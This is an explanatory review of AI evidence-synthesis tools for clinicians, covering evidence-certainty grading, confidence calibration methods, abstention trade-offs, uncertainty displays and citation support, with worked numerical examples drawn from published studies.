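A rating can also be too high if it covers only the papers that the tool retrieved. Suppose six of ten trials found a benefit and four found none, and the search returns five of the favourable ones. The retrieved evidence would look consistent, and even a perfect rater would grade it too highly. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence returned for 150 prompts. They confirmed no fabricated references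 and found mostly recent papers from high-impact journals, with more concentration on particular journals in some specialties than in others. These are good signs for the quality of each paper, but they don't show whether the tool missed a small negative trial in an obscure journal, and a certainty rating depends on such omissions.

A low score can be equally hard to interpret. In the salicylic acid example from Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026), the closest article the tool retrieved covered a different concentration for an unrelated condition. The evidence score of 1 could mean that nobody has done the relevant study or that the search missed it. The tool should display "no direct comparison found in the sources searched" and list those sources.

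According to iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, OpenEvidence acknowledges several of these problems, though iatroX is a competitor, so its summary needs some caution. The acknowledged problems include missed studies and double counting, where several papers analyse the same patients or a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several studies) appears alongside the trials it already contains. In the aspirin question, for example, the two sets of estimates for people with high calcium scores come from the same cohort, but software that grades each paper separately could easily and wrongly treat them as independent findings.

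### Agreement with human raters

There seems to be no independent study yet of how often EvidenceGrade agrees with human raters, and the launch announcement gives no such figures. The nearest evidence comes from tests of general language models on risk of bias, one of GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down.

For randomised trials, reviewers judge the risk of bias as low, high or somewhere in between. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared language models' judgements with those in Cochrane systematic reviews. The overall judgements matched 57.5% of the time for the effect of being assigned to a treatment and 70% of the time for the effect of adhering to it. Some of the mismatch reflects disagreement among human reviewers. On selective reporting of results, for example, the models agreed with Cochrane 73.8% of the time but with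 a separate set of human reviewers 93.8% of the time.

*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* also found that ChatGPT-4o's agreement with human reviewers was better than chance but clearly below the roughly 80% that people achieve with each other in the best studies.

Observational studies are harder to rate. Wang and colleagues found that GPT matched human reviewers' overall judgement only 23% of the time, and their judgement of how the studies selected participants 14.3% of the time. Claude was consistent from one run to the next but agreed poorly with the reviewers, so a vendor's claim of stable ratings does not show that the ratings are right. Gemini did best, but the researchers still concluded that off-the-shelf models cannot rate these studies reliably.

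Errors in the separate judgements can add up. If software got each of the five reasons for rating down right 75% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all five right in about 24% of ratings. Some errors would not change the final level and others would cancel out, so the overall rating would be right more often than that. But a good score on risk of bias alone is weak evidence that the full rating is right. Newer models may do better, which a vendor could show by comparing its own ratings with published ones. However, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found in its survey that reports of good performance rarely came with safeguards that anyone could verify.

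The GRADE Working Group is building its own tool, GRADErater, with a more conservative design. In *AI-enabled GRADE*, Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe decision rules for each reason to rate evidence down or up. They drew the rules from official guidance, and GRADE experts validated them. Human oversight is one of the tool's seven principles, and generative AI features will come later. The developers are still evaluating the first version and have not yet sought the group's formal approval.

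GRADErater could save reviewers a great deal of time, but it works from meta-analyses, so it won't help with a question for which nobody has pooled the studies. EvidenceGrade aims to fill that gap. Another group, which is developing an AI instrument for a simpler version of GRADE, lists on the EBHC Conference website what a person still has to specify and check, including the original question, the source for patients' starting risk, and the threshold for the rating. In the aspirin example, changing the threshold alone changed the rating by one level. A doctor who types one sentence into a search box has specified none of these, so the software has to choose them, and it should display its choices.

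### Asking a language model for a grade

The simplest way to automate a rating is to ask a language model how strong the evidence is. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested this approach in June on 22 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can download and inspect. They ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and included general, medical and reasoning models.

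Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 short clinical claims from public sources and gave 20,611 of them one of four grades, from high to very low. He then compared two ways of getting a grade from each model. The first was to ask the model for it. The second used the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a claim, instead of its written answer. He trained a linear estimator, a simple statistical formula, to predict the grade from these numbers. He left the models unchanged and tested both methods on 3,093 claims kept out of the training.

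Tayebi Arasteh's main measure for the estimator was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures how well a score separates two groups. Suppose three weakly supported claims get warning scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two well-supported claims get 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each weakly supported claim with each well-supported one gives six pairs. The weakly supported claim has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores give 50% on average and perfect separation gives 100%. Because there were four grades, he calculated the AUROC for each grade against the other three and took the average.

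The estimator's median AUROC across the 22 models was 71.8%, so every model contained some information about the grade. The grades that the models stated were typically less accurate than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Their median accuracy was 22.2% with only an instruction and 21.8% with eight examples as well. That comparison excludes six models that gave no usable answers to the plain instruction.

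The estimator's median accuracy of 47.0% is higher than that 25%, but a program that answered "low" every time would have scored 48.5%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because it measures whether higher scores go with higher grades. It was 0.34 for the estimator and close to zero for the stated grades (−0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them).

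The estimator had mostly learned from the hidden states which words go with which source of claims. A simple text classifier that counted words and word fragments reached an AUROC of 78.9%, higher than the estimator reached with any language model, and adding the hidden states to the classifier made its results worse. The estimator worked best with the smallest model and worst with the reasoning models. When Tayebi Arasteh trained it on two grading frameworks and tested it on a third, its AUROC fell to 52.0%, no better than chance.

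The grades are another weakness. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 (96%) are findings from single trials in Trialstreamer, an automatically compiled database. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by their risk-of-bias scores and labelled the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. "Very low" therefore means "worse than most trials in this database", which is not its meaning in GRADE. About three-quarters of the 513 "high" claims describe practices that later trials overturned, and these claims keep the grade they appeared to deserve beforehand. This is legitimate because strong evidence sometimes turns out to be wrong, but it makes "high" an unusual category here.

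The models were also given only the claim, without the study behind it. A human expert could not grade "the drug reduced pain at 12 weeks" without knowing how many people took part or whether they knew which treatment they were getting. Evidence-synthesis tools have at least some of that information in the passages they retrieve. The study tested no closed frontier model, and Tayebi Arasteh notes that better prompts or some extra training might narrow the gap. The results don't show that EvidenceGrade fails, because OpenEvidence trained its software for this task and scores papers rather than isolated claims.

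He proposes putting an external check, such as his estimator or a text classifier, between the model and the clinician to flag weakly supported claims. The figures don't yet justify such a check. The flag was right for a median of 70.6% of claims, but 72.9% of the test claims were weakly supported, so flagging every claim would have been right more often. The estimator also failed on an unfamiliar grading framework, so a vendor could not assume that it would work on new material. The negative finding is more useful to a designer, because it implies that a tool should not print a grade that a language model produced from the wording of a claim alone.

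### Choosing what to show

A tool can import ratings that people have already made, generate ratings for people to review, or describe the studies without grading the evidence.

Importing a rating is the best option when a recent one exists for the same question. OpenEvidence already shows Cochrane reviews through a partnership it announced in March. A tool that imports a rating should also import the outcome, the population, the date and the reasons for rating down, because the rating is valid only for that combination. A high rating for bleeding in people without cardiovascular disease doesn't automatically apply to people with calcium scores above 400. The tool should therefore show "high certainty for people without cardiovascular disease, not rated for people with high calcium scores".

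Automated rating with human review makes sense for common questions. Nobody can check the ratings for tens of millions of queries a month, but thousands of doctors ask about the same drugs. A vendor could have methodologists review the ratings for the most frequent questions, reuse them until a new study appears, and label all other ratings as unreviewed. The doctor reading the answer can't do this review, because checking a certainty rating requires looking at all the studies, not just those on the screen. Before release, the vendor should compare its ratings with published ones outcome by outcome, as iatroX's *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* suggests, because agreement on whole answers can hide errors about harms.

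For everything else, the tool should describe the studies and omit the letter. This takes longer to read, and some clinicians will not know how much to discount an observational study. But a doctor can check a description against the paper in a minute or two, while checking a B would mean repeating the appraisal. For the aspirin question, the display could be:

> In ten randomised trials of 119,130 people, who were not selected by calcium score, the odds of **major gastrointestinal bleeding** were 58% higher with aspirin. For people with a calcium score of 400 or more, a model estimated about 10 fewer **cardiovascular events** per 1,000 people treated, but the time span was not stated. The model used one observational study, which left out people over 70 or at high risk of bleeding. No human-reviewed certainty rating was found for this estimate. As of 2022, no randomised trial had tested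 using calcium scores to decide who takes aspirin.

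## Stating the tool's own confidence and its knowledge gaps

The aspirin display above describes the studies, but it doesn't show how likely the tool is to have reported them correctly or what the search may have missed. System confidence is the tool's estimate of the chance that its answer is correct, and it is separate from the certainty of the evidence.

A tool should attach its confidence to individual statements, or at least make clear whether the number covers one statement or the whole answer. A multiple-choice exam question has one correct option, but an answer about aspirin contains ten or more statements. If each of ten statements has a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 74%. Most of the tests below use exam questions or single diagnoses, so a tool that writes paragraphs may do worse than their results suggest.

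### Calibration, with an example

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers turn out correct. If a tool labels a large number of answers "70% sure", about 70% of them should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Evaluators sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

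calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose experts mark 200 answers from a tool (invented figures):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% | 100/200 × 0.12 = 0.06 |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 60/200 × 0 = 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 40/200 × 0 = 0 |

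The calibration error is 0.06, which a vendor could advertise as "accurate to within 6 percentage points on average". Yet answers with the most trusted label, 90%, are wrong 22% of the time, when a doctor would expect 10%. The average error is small because the other two labels are exactly right. Buyers should ask for the whole table, including the number of answers in each row. The 50% label was tested on only 40 answers, so its true accuracy could easily be 35% or 65%.

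A second measure, used in *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), is the share of all answers that are both wrong and above a high-confidence cut-off. With a cut-off of 80%, the example has 22 such answers out of 200, or 11%.

Good calibration is not enough either. A tool that labelled all 200 answers "70% sure" would have a calibration error of zero, because 140 of them are right, but the label would not show which ones to check. AUROC, introduced in the previous section, measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. With the example's original labels, it is 62% (counting ties as half), not far above the 50% expected from random labels. Changing the "90%" label to "78%" would remove the calibration error but leave the AUROC at 62%. *Temperature scaling*, a common correction that rescales a model's raw scores and takes little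 compute, has the same limitation, as *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) points out.

### Five ways to estimate confidence

| Method | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a number | A few extra words per answer | Any model |
| Read the token probabilities (the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word it wrote) | Almost nothing | A model whose provider releases them |
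| Repeat the question and measure agreement | Typically 5 to 15 answers, plus comparing them | Any model |
| Run a separate check of the answer | Several further model calls, sometimes a second search | Any model |
| Conformal prediction | A set of expert-marked questions in advance, then almost nothing | A score from one of the other methods |

Asking a model how confident it is works badly with older models. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models available in 2024 on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. Each model had to give the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The models nearly always gave confidences above 80, in multiples of five, whether their answers were right or wrong. The AUROC of these confidences ranged from 51% to 70%.

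Newer models may do better. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5, the newest, answered 82.8% correctly with an average confidence of 80.9% and a calibration error of 0.04. GPT-4o answered 78.4% correctly, but its average confidence was 90.9%. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, answered only half correctly but had an average confidence of 98.7%. The researchers also added warnings to the prompt, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, and they count it as a failure that confidence barely changed. That seems harsh, because the questions were still complete and the models still got about as many right.

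In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did for all nine models, with AUROCs from 71% to 87%. GPT-4o, for example, got about 11 of every 100 questions wrong. The best cut-off on token probability flagged about 28 answers per 100, including nearly 10 of the 11 wrong ones, while the best cut-off on stated confidence flagged about 38, including 8 of the wrong ones. Both sets of results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same questions they used to test them.

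The evidence is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification* cites a 2023 study of general-knowledge questions in which chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, with up to half the calibration error. A vendor should therefore compare the two measures on its own questions.

Token probabilities also suit exams better than paragraphs, because an exam answer is a single letter and one probability covers it. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from longer text, in which a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity" and wrote the term in five pieces. The first piece, "Ant", had a low probability, but once the model had written it, the other four were almost inevitable, so the average was 0.754, which is fairly high for a wrong diagnosis. Token probabilities are not always available,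 either. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their providers did not release them at the time, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5.

Measuring agreement avoids the access problem. The software asks the same question several times, with the model's randomness turned up, and checks whether the answers match. Simple matching would treat "low potassium" and "hypokalaemia" as different answers, so *semantic entropy* first groups answers that have the same meaning. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, calculate it as

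entropy = −Σ P(C) log₁₀ P(C)

where P(C) is the share of answers in group C. Suppose a tool answers the potassium question 15 times. Twelve answers attribute the level of 2.4 to the thiazide alone and three recommend looking for another cause. The entropy is −(0.8 × log₁₀ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₁₀ 0.2), or about 0.22. It would be 0 if all 15 agreed and about 1.18 if all 15 differed.

Wienholt and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 706 questions about radiology images, and it answered 51.7% correctly. When they discarded every question with an entropy above 0.3, accuracy rose to 76.3%, but only 334 questions (47%) remained. With GPT-4.1, 499 questions remained, and accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.8% according to the abstract, or to about 68% in the separate results for the two sets of images. The 0.3 cut-off was the stricter of the two they tried, but it is still fairly lenient. If nine of 15 answers agree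 and the other six share a different conclusion, the entropy is 0.29, so the question passes.

Repeating the question can't catch an error that the model makes every time. In one case GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer, "Noncontrast MRI", in all 15 runs, so the entropy was 0. On questions about abnormalities, the hardest kind, filtering lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 12.8% to 9.7%. The model had answered 28 of the 31 questions that passed the filter incorrectly. Ren and colleagues describe how a model could repeat an error with common diseases. Given only "fever", it may answer "flu" every time because flu is frequent in its training data, although a cold or pneumonia would fit just as well.

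*MedNuggetizer* (Donabauer, Ateia and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to medical literature by extracting statements from each guideline or study five times and keeping those that appear in at least four runs. Two urologists rated the statements highly for relevance, but the study did not test whether agreement between runs predicts accuracy. The rule could also remove important exceptions. If a model extracts a warning about kidney disease 60% of the time, the warning has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in at least four of the five runs. Designers should probably apply a looser rule to harms than to benefits.

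The method is also expensive. Answering each of OpenEvidence's 42 million monthly queries 15 times would mean generating 630 million answers a month, before comparing any of them. A vendor could save money by repeating only the extraction of doses, effect sizes and contraindications.

A separate check estimates confidence after the model has written its answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the model is prompted to label its answer true or false and the probability of "true" is used as the confidence. Another version, Two-Phase Verification, breaks the reasoning into factual claims and turns each into a question. The model answers each question once without the original reasoning and once with it, and disagreement between the two answers lowers the confidence.

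Ren and colleagues built a checker called MedConf that also accounts for what the doctor or patient has not mentioned. In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model diagnoses appendicitis. MedConf retrieves 15 passages about appendicitis and turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each rated for importance. It marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by the patient's account. Fever is supported, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so confidence in the diagnosis is only 30 out of 100.

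MedConf's developers compared it with 27 other methods on 583 consultations and case reports, revealing between 1% and 100% of each patient's information. On one set of synthetic cases with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUROC was about 13 percentage points above the other methods' average. This is promising, but the developers ran the test themselves, and the same model makes the diagnosis and checks it, so one misunderstanding may affect both steps.

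None of the 27 existing methods was reliable on every dataset. The entropy of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 77% on licensing-exam cases and 50% on the synthetic ones. GPT-4.1's stated confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones on the licensing-exam cases. Its correlations with accuracy were 0.98 or more, but each was calculated from just six averages, one for each level of patient information. They show that average confidence rises as the model gets more information, which is useful, but not that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

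Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and, unlike the other methods, gives a mathematical guarantee of how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a tool assigns a confidence to each possible cause of low potassium. Developers take 99 past cases with known causes and record the confidence the tool gave to the true cause in each. For 90% coverage, they sort the 99 numbers from highest to lowest and take the 90th (in general, the number at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up). If that number is 15%, the tool lists every cause with a confidence of at least 15% for each new patient. If it assigns 55% to the thiazide, 25% to vomiting, 12% to low magnesium and 8% to an overactive adrenal gland, the doctor sees the thiazide and vomiting.

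Across new patients, the list will contain the true cause at least 90% of the time, even if the original confidences are badly calibrated. This guarantee depends mainly on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new cases and the 99 old ones could have come in any order from the same pool. A tool calibrated on clinic patients loses the guarantee in intensive care, and developers need to recalibrate it whenever they change the model.

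The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If 80% of cases are common, and the list contains the right cause in 98% of common cases but only 58% of rare ones, overall coverage is still 90%. A poor model can meet the target by listing almost every cause. Conformal prediction suits diagnosis or choosing between drugs better than it suits a written summary, which has no fixed list of possible answers.

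### Types of knowledge gap and how to detect them

A doctor can't tell from a low confidence score what is missing. Fan (2025), in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, distinguishes gaps in research, conflicting information, incomplete facts about the patient, and patients unlike those in the data. An evidence-synthesis tool also has to account for failures in its own search. The tests below are design suggestions and have not been validated.

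| Gap | How to test for it | What to tell the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| No study exists | Search again with broader terms and in trial registries; look for a systematic review that found no eligible studies | Which sources the tool searched, up to what date, and whether a review also found nothing |
| A study exists but the search missed it | Compare each retrieved passage with the patient, intervention, comparison and outcome in the question; if none matches, rewrite the query and search again | That the first search failed, if the second one does too |
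| Sources conflict | Extract each source's conclusion for the same outcome and type of patient, then compare them in pairs | Each position, with its date and type of evidence |
| A source is outdated | Look for a newer edition from the same organisation, a retraction or a later trial | The newer source, or the age of the old one |
| A patient fact is missing | Answer the question with the fact set each way and see whether the answer changes | Which fact to supply, and why it matters |

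The first two gaps look the same in a single search. Retrieval always returns the closest passages it has, so the model receives sixteen passages on thiazides whether or not any of them covers severe potassium loss. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* argues that retrieval allows safer refusals when evidence is absent, but this is true only if the software checks whether the passages are sufficient before the model writes. Kim and colleagues found that insufficient passages are common.

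A vendor can test directly whether the tool reports gaps in its knowledge. It could take 100 questions that each depend on one important trial, remove those trials from the collection, and count how often the tool reports a gap instead of answering from loosely related papers. It should also run the same questions with the trials still in the collection, because a tool that always reports a gap would otherwise get full marks.

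The tool should report a conflict only when sources disagree on the same question. The US Preventive Services Task Force and the Society of Cardiovascular CT give different advice on aspirin for a 68-year-old with a calcium score of 400, so the tool should report that conflict. A trial that found more bleeding and another that found fewer heart attacks do not conflict, because they measured different outcomes. Dates also matter, because a tool with only the Task Force's 2022 recommendation would miss what the ACC wrote in 2026.

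The test in the table for missing patient facts picks out only those that would change the tool's answer. Suppose the tool answers the potassium question once for a patient with normal magnesium and once for a patient with low magnesium. The second answer would include replacing the magnesium, so the tool should request the magnesium level. If the answer is the same whether or not the patient smokes, the tool doesn't need to request smoking status. But the number of combinations grows quickly with each added fact, so developers would need to limit the test to a short list of facts for each drug or condition.

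### Asking back, giving a partial answer or declining

If the missing fact would change the answer and the doctor probably knows it, the tool should ask. Ren and colleagues found that diagnostic accuracy rose roughly in line with the amount of patient information for both models they tested. In their example of a good exchange, the tool responds to stomach pain, nausea and fever by asking about diarrhoea, then about illness in the family, before suggesting gastroenteritis. The tool can reasonably ask one or two questions, but a doctor between patients won't fill in a form, so it should then give an answer for each possibility ("if magnesium is low...").

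Declining to answer means withholding all or part of an answer for lack of enough grounds. It makes sense when the search found nothing relevant or when the tool's confidence is too low. Weak evidence alone is not a reason to decline, as the salicylic acid example showed. A partial answer suits a gap that affects only some statements, as in the aspirin display, which shows the bleeding figures and what no trial has tested.

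The 200 invented answers show what declining achieves:

| Rule | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Error rate | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 200 (100%) | 60 | 30% | 0 |
| Withhold the "50% sure" answers | 160 (80%) | 40 | 25% | 20 |
| Give only the "90% sure" answers | 100 (50%) | 22 | 22% | 62 |

The first step removes 20 wrong answers and 20 correct ones. The second removes another 18 wrong answers but also 42 correct ones, because most of the "70% sure" answers were right. Half the questions now go unanswered, and the error rate is still 22%.

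Whether the tool should decline to answer depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −L, and declining is worth 0. Answering is better when the chance of being correct is greater than L / (1 + L). If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 75%, so the tool should give only the "90% sure" answers. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%. Applying these thresholds properly depends on good calibration. A tool that relied on its own labels would still give the "90% sure" answers at the 80% threshold, although only 78% of them are correct. In every 100 such answers, the 22 wrong ones would do more harm (22 × 4 = 88) than the 78 correct ones would do good.

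Declining to answer is more valuable when the model performs poorly. In the radiology study, the stricter cut-off withheld about 260 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 110 of its correct ones, a much better ratio than in the second step of the example, which withheld 18 wrong answers and 42 correct ones. But the radiology questions were so hard for GPT-4o that nearly a quarter of the answers it still gave were wrong.

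Declining to answer can also do harm. A doctor who has time can look the question up in a reference work, but withholding the dose of adrenaline from a doctor treating anaphylaxis could harm the patient. Frequent refusals may send doctors to a general chatbot that answers everything, which would be worse than a cautious partial answer. In one evaluation, described in the section on testing, UpToDate Expert AI declined 19% of the questions. When a tool declines, it should at least give the reason, the sources it searched and the closest relevant guideline.

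Language models often fail to decline to answer on their own. Tahermazandarani and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark by Madhusudhan and colleagues in which even advanced models frequently answered when they should have abstained. In their own test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each of 500 questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

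| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 96.3% | 82.8% |

GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors, so a vendor could have withheld many of GPT-5's wrong answers by setting a confidence cut-off. A tool that relied on the model to choose "insufficient information" would not have withheld them.

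The test is also slightly unfair because the questions still contained enough information to find the right answer. Only the correct option was missing, so "none of these" would have been a more accurate choice. In real use, the information is usually missing. Still, every model selected a wrong answer instead of the only acceptable one more than 60% of the time, which suggests that developers should build the decision to decline into the software around the model instead of relying on a prompt instruction.

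### How words, numbers and colours affect reliance

Well-calibrated confidence is useful only if people follow the tool less when it is wrong without ignoring it when it is right. There is little evidence on how clinicians respond. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant using software that was right 81% of the time. When the software displayed low confidence, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to make a diagnosis. When it displayed high confidence, they trusted it more, and their accuracy was slightly lower.

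Participants responded to low scores as a designer would want. The drop in accuracy with high scores could be overreliance, as the researchers conclude. But every participant went through the conditions in the same order, starting without help, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the result. The study tested software that classified images, and clinicians may respond differently to a paragraph with citations.

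A tool can also convey uncertainty by listing alternatives. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosed radiology cases with a language model's advice in different formats or with no advice. Compared with physicians who had no advice, those who saw a plain answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second relied on lenient scoring, which counted a case as correct if the diagnosis appeared anywhere in the physician's top five. These results don't rule out a useful effect, but they give no reason to think that a list of alternatives is enough by itself.

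Clinicians may also ignore information about a tool's uncertainty. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may treat each output as simply correct or incorrect if uncertainty displays are too complex or don't fit the way they work.

Frequencies seem to be easier to use than percentages. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites a skin cancer screening experiment in which frequencies helped users adjust their reliance on the software and reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Designers who use a frequency also have to specify what the number counts. "78%" beside a statement about aspirin could mean the chance that the statement is correct, the share of patients who benefit, or the certainty of the evidence. Designers can avoid this ambiguity by writing "In testing, 78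 of 100 statements with this label were correct."

The most detailed experiment on language-model answers used members of the public who had degrees but no medical job. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 of them eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

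None of the displays made participants more accurate. The group without uncertainty information got 65.7% of the questions right, and the others got between 61.7% and 64.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The displays did change behaviour, though not always as intended. Red highlighting increased agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so the colours seem to have made people more trusting without helping them spot errors. This may be because words without highlighting looked as if someone had verified them.

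Showing a score for each reasoning step reduced checking. These participants clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information, and also searched the web less. They agreed with the model about as often as that group did but were less confident in their own answers. This is worrying for a clinical tool, because participants used the display in place of the sources. The single score did not significantly reduce checking, so it is safer than the more detailed displays, but it didn't improve decisions either.

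Displaying uncertainty may still be useful despite these results. The scores came from a small model and were often too high for wrong answers, and no display can help if the scores are poor. The method of estimating confidence also varied with the display. The highlighting used token probabilities, while the other two displays used numbers the model output as its confidence, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the colour from the quality of the estimate.

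Tentative wording has mixed effects. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "There is uncertainty, but..." did. In *But it sounded confident*, people rated a medical chatbot as confident whether its phrasing was confident or tentative. Disclaimers made them only slightly more willing to seek a second opinion, and the effect depended heavily on the scenario. Adding "may" or "possibly" is therefore unlikely to be enough to convey a tool's uncertainty. GRADE also uses "may reduce" to indicate low-certainty evidence, so a tool that used "may" for its own uncertainty as well would make the two hard to tell apart.

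The safest design on current evidence is to state the specific gap in words and give the confidence as a frequency, close to the statement it applies to. For the potassium question, using the invented trial from the first section, that could be:

> In one trial of 1,000 people taking thiazides, 2 had a potassium below 2.5, so a level of 2.4 is unusual and may have another cause. You did not give a magnesium level or mention vomiting, diarrhoea or other medicines. The search found no studies of severe potassium loss in people over 70. In testing, 78 of 100 statements with this confidence label were correct.

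Nobody has shown that this particular display improves decisions, so a vendor should test it by showing clinicians a mixture of right and wrong answers. The display should reduce their agreement with the wrong answers more than with the right ones, and they should open the sources at least as often as they do without it.

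## Linking each statement to a source that supports it

A doctor who reads that only 2 of 1,000 people on thiazides had a potassium below 2.5 may want to see the study before she looks for another cause of a patient's low potassium. Source traceability means she can go from that statement to the exact passage that supports it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that a list of references under the answer doesn't provide this. She would still have to find which paper contains the number, and where.

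Even a link to a single passage can mislead a clinician. The source might not exist, or might not support the statement. It might support the statement even though the tool generated the answer from its training data and found the source afterwards. The journal might have retracted the source, a newer edition might have replaced it, or better evidence might outweigh it. A tool can avoid one of these problems but not another, so a buyer needs separate results for each.

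### Sources that do not exist

Chatbots without a search function used to invent references regularly. Tools that retrieve documents before they answer have largely solved this problem. Lotan and colleagues audited 4,979 OpenEvidence references and confirmed no fabrications, but found attribution errors in three abstracts. If the references were independent of one another, finding no fabrications would put the true rate below about 1 in 1,600. The audit did not test whether the references support what OpenEvidence wrote, so a vendor cannot use it as evidence that cited sources support a tool's statements.

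General chatbots cite sources less reliably than OpenEvidence, a medical tool. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* checked the references that language models gave on hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis. All 47 from OpenEvidence were verifiable, but reviewers classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 references, 34 named a guideline without enough detail to identify the document. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed and Islam, 2026), a small study of 17 claims about causes of disease, also found that eight models often failed to supply valid articles.

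These counts depend on the definition of a bad reference. The hypospadias reviewers coded every article they could not retrieve as fabricated, whereas *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* warns that a source may exist even if it cannot be retrieved. The scale in *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* scores a guideline or a book zero, the same as an invented paper. A buyer who sees "2% invalid references" should ask what counted as invalid.

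### Sources that do not support the statement

Citation support means that the cited passage backs the statement that cites it. The best-known measurement of this is now mainly of historical interest. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline called SourceCheckup and used it to check about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven language models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

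Percentages like these are easy to confuse. Suppose an answer makes ten statements, cites a source for eight of them, and the sources support six. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 80% of statements have a citation, or that 75% of cited statements are supported. Only 60% of all statements are both cited and supported. A doctor needs this last figure, because she can't check a statement that has no source.

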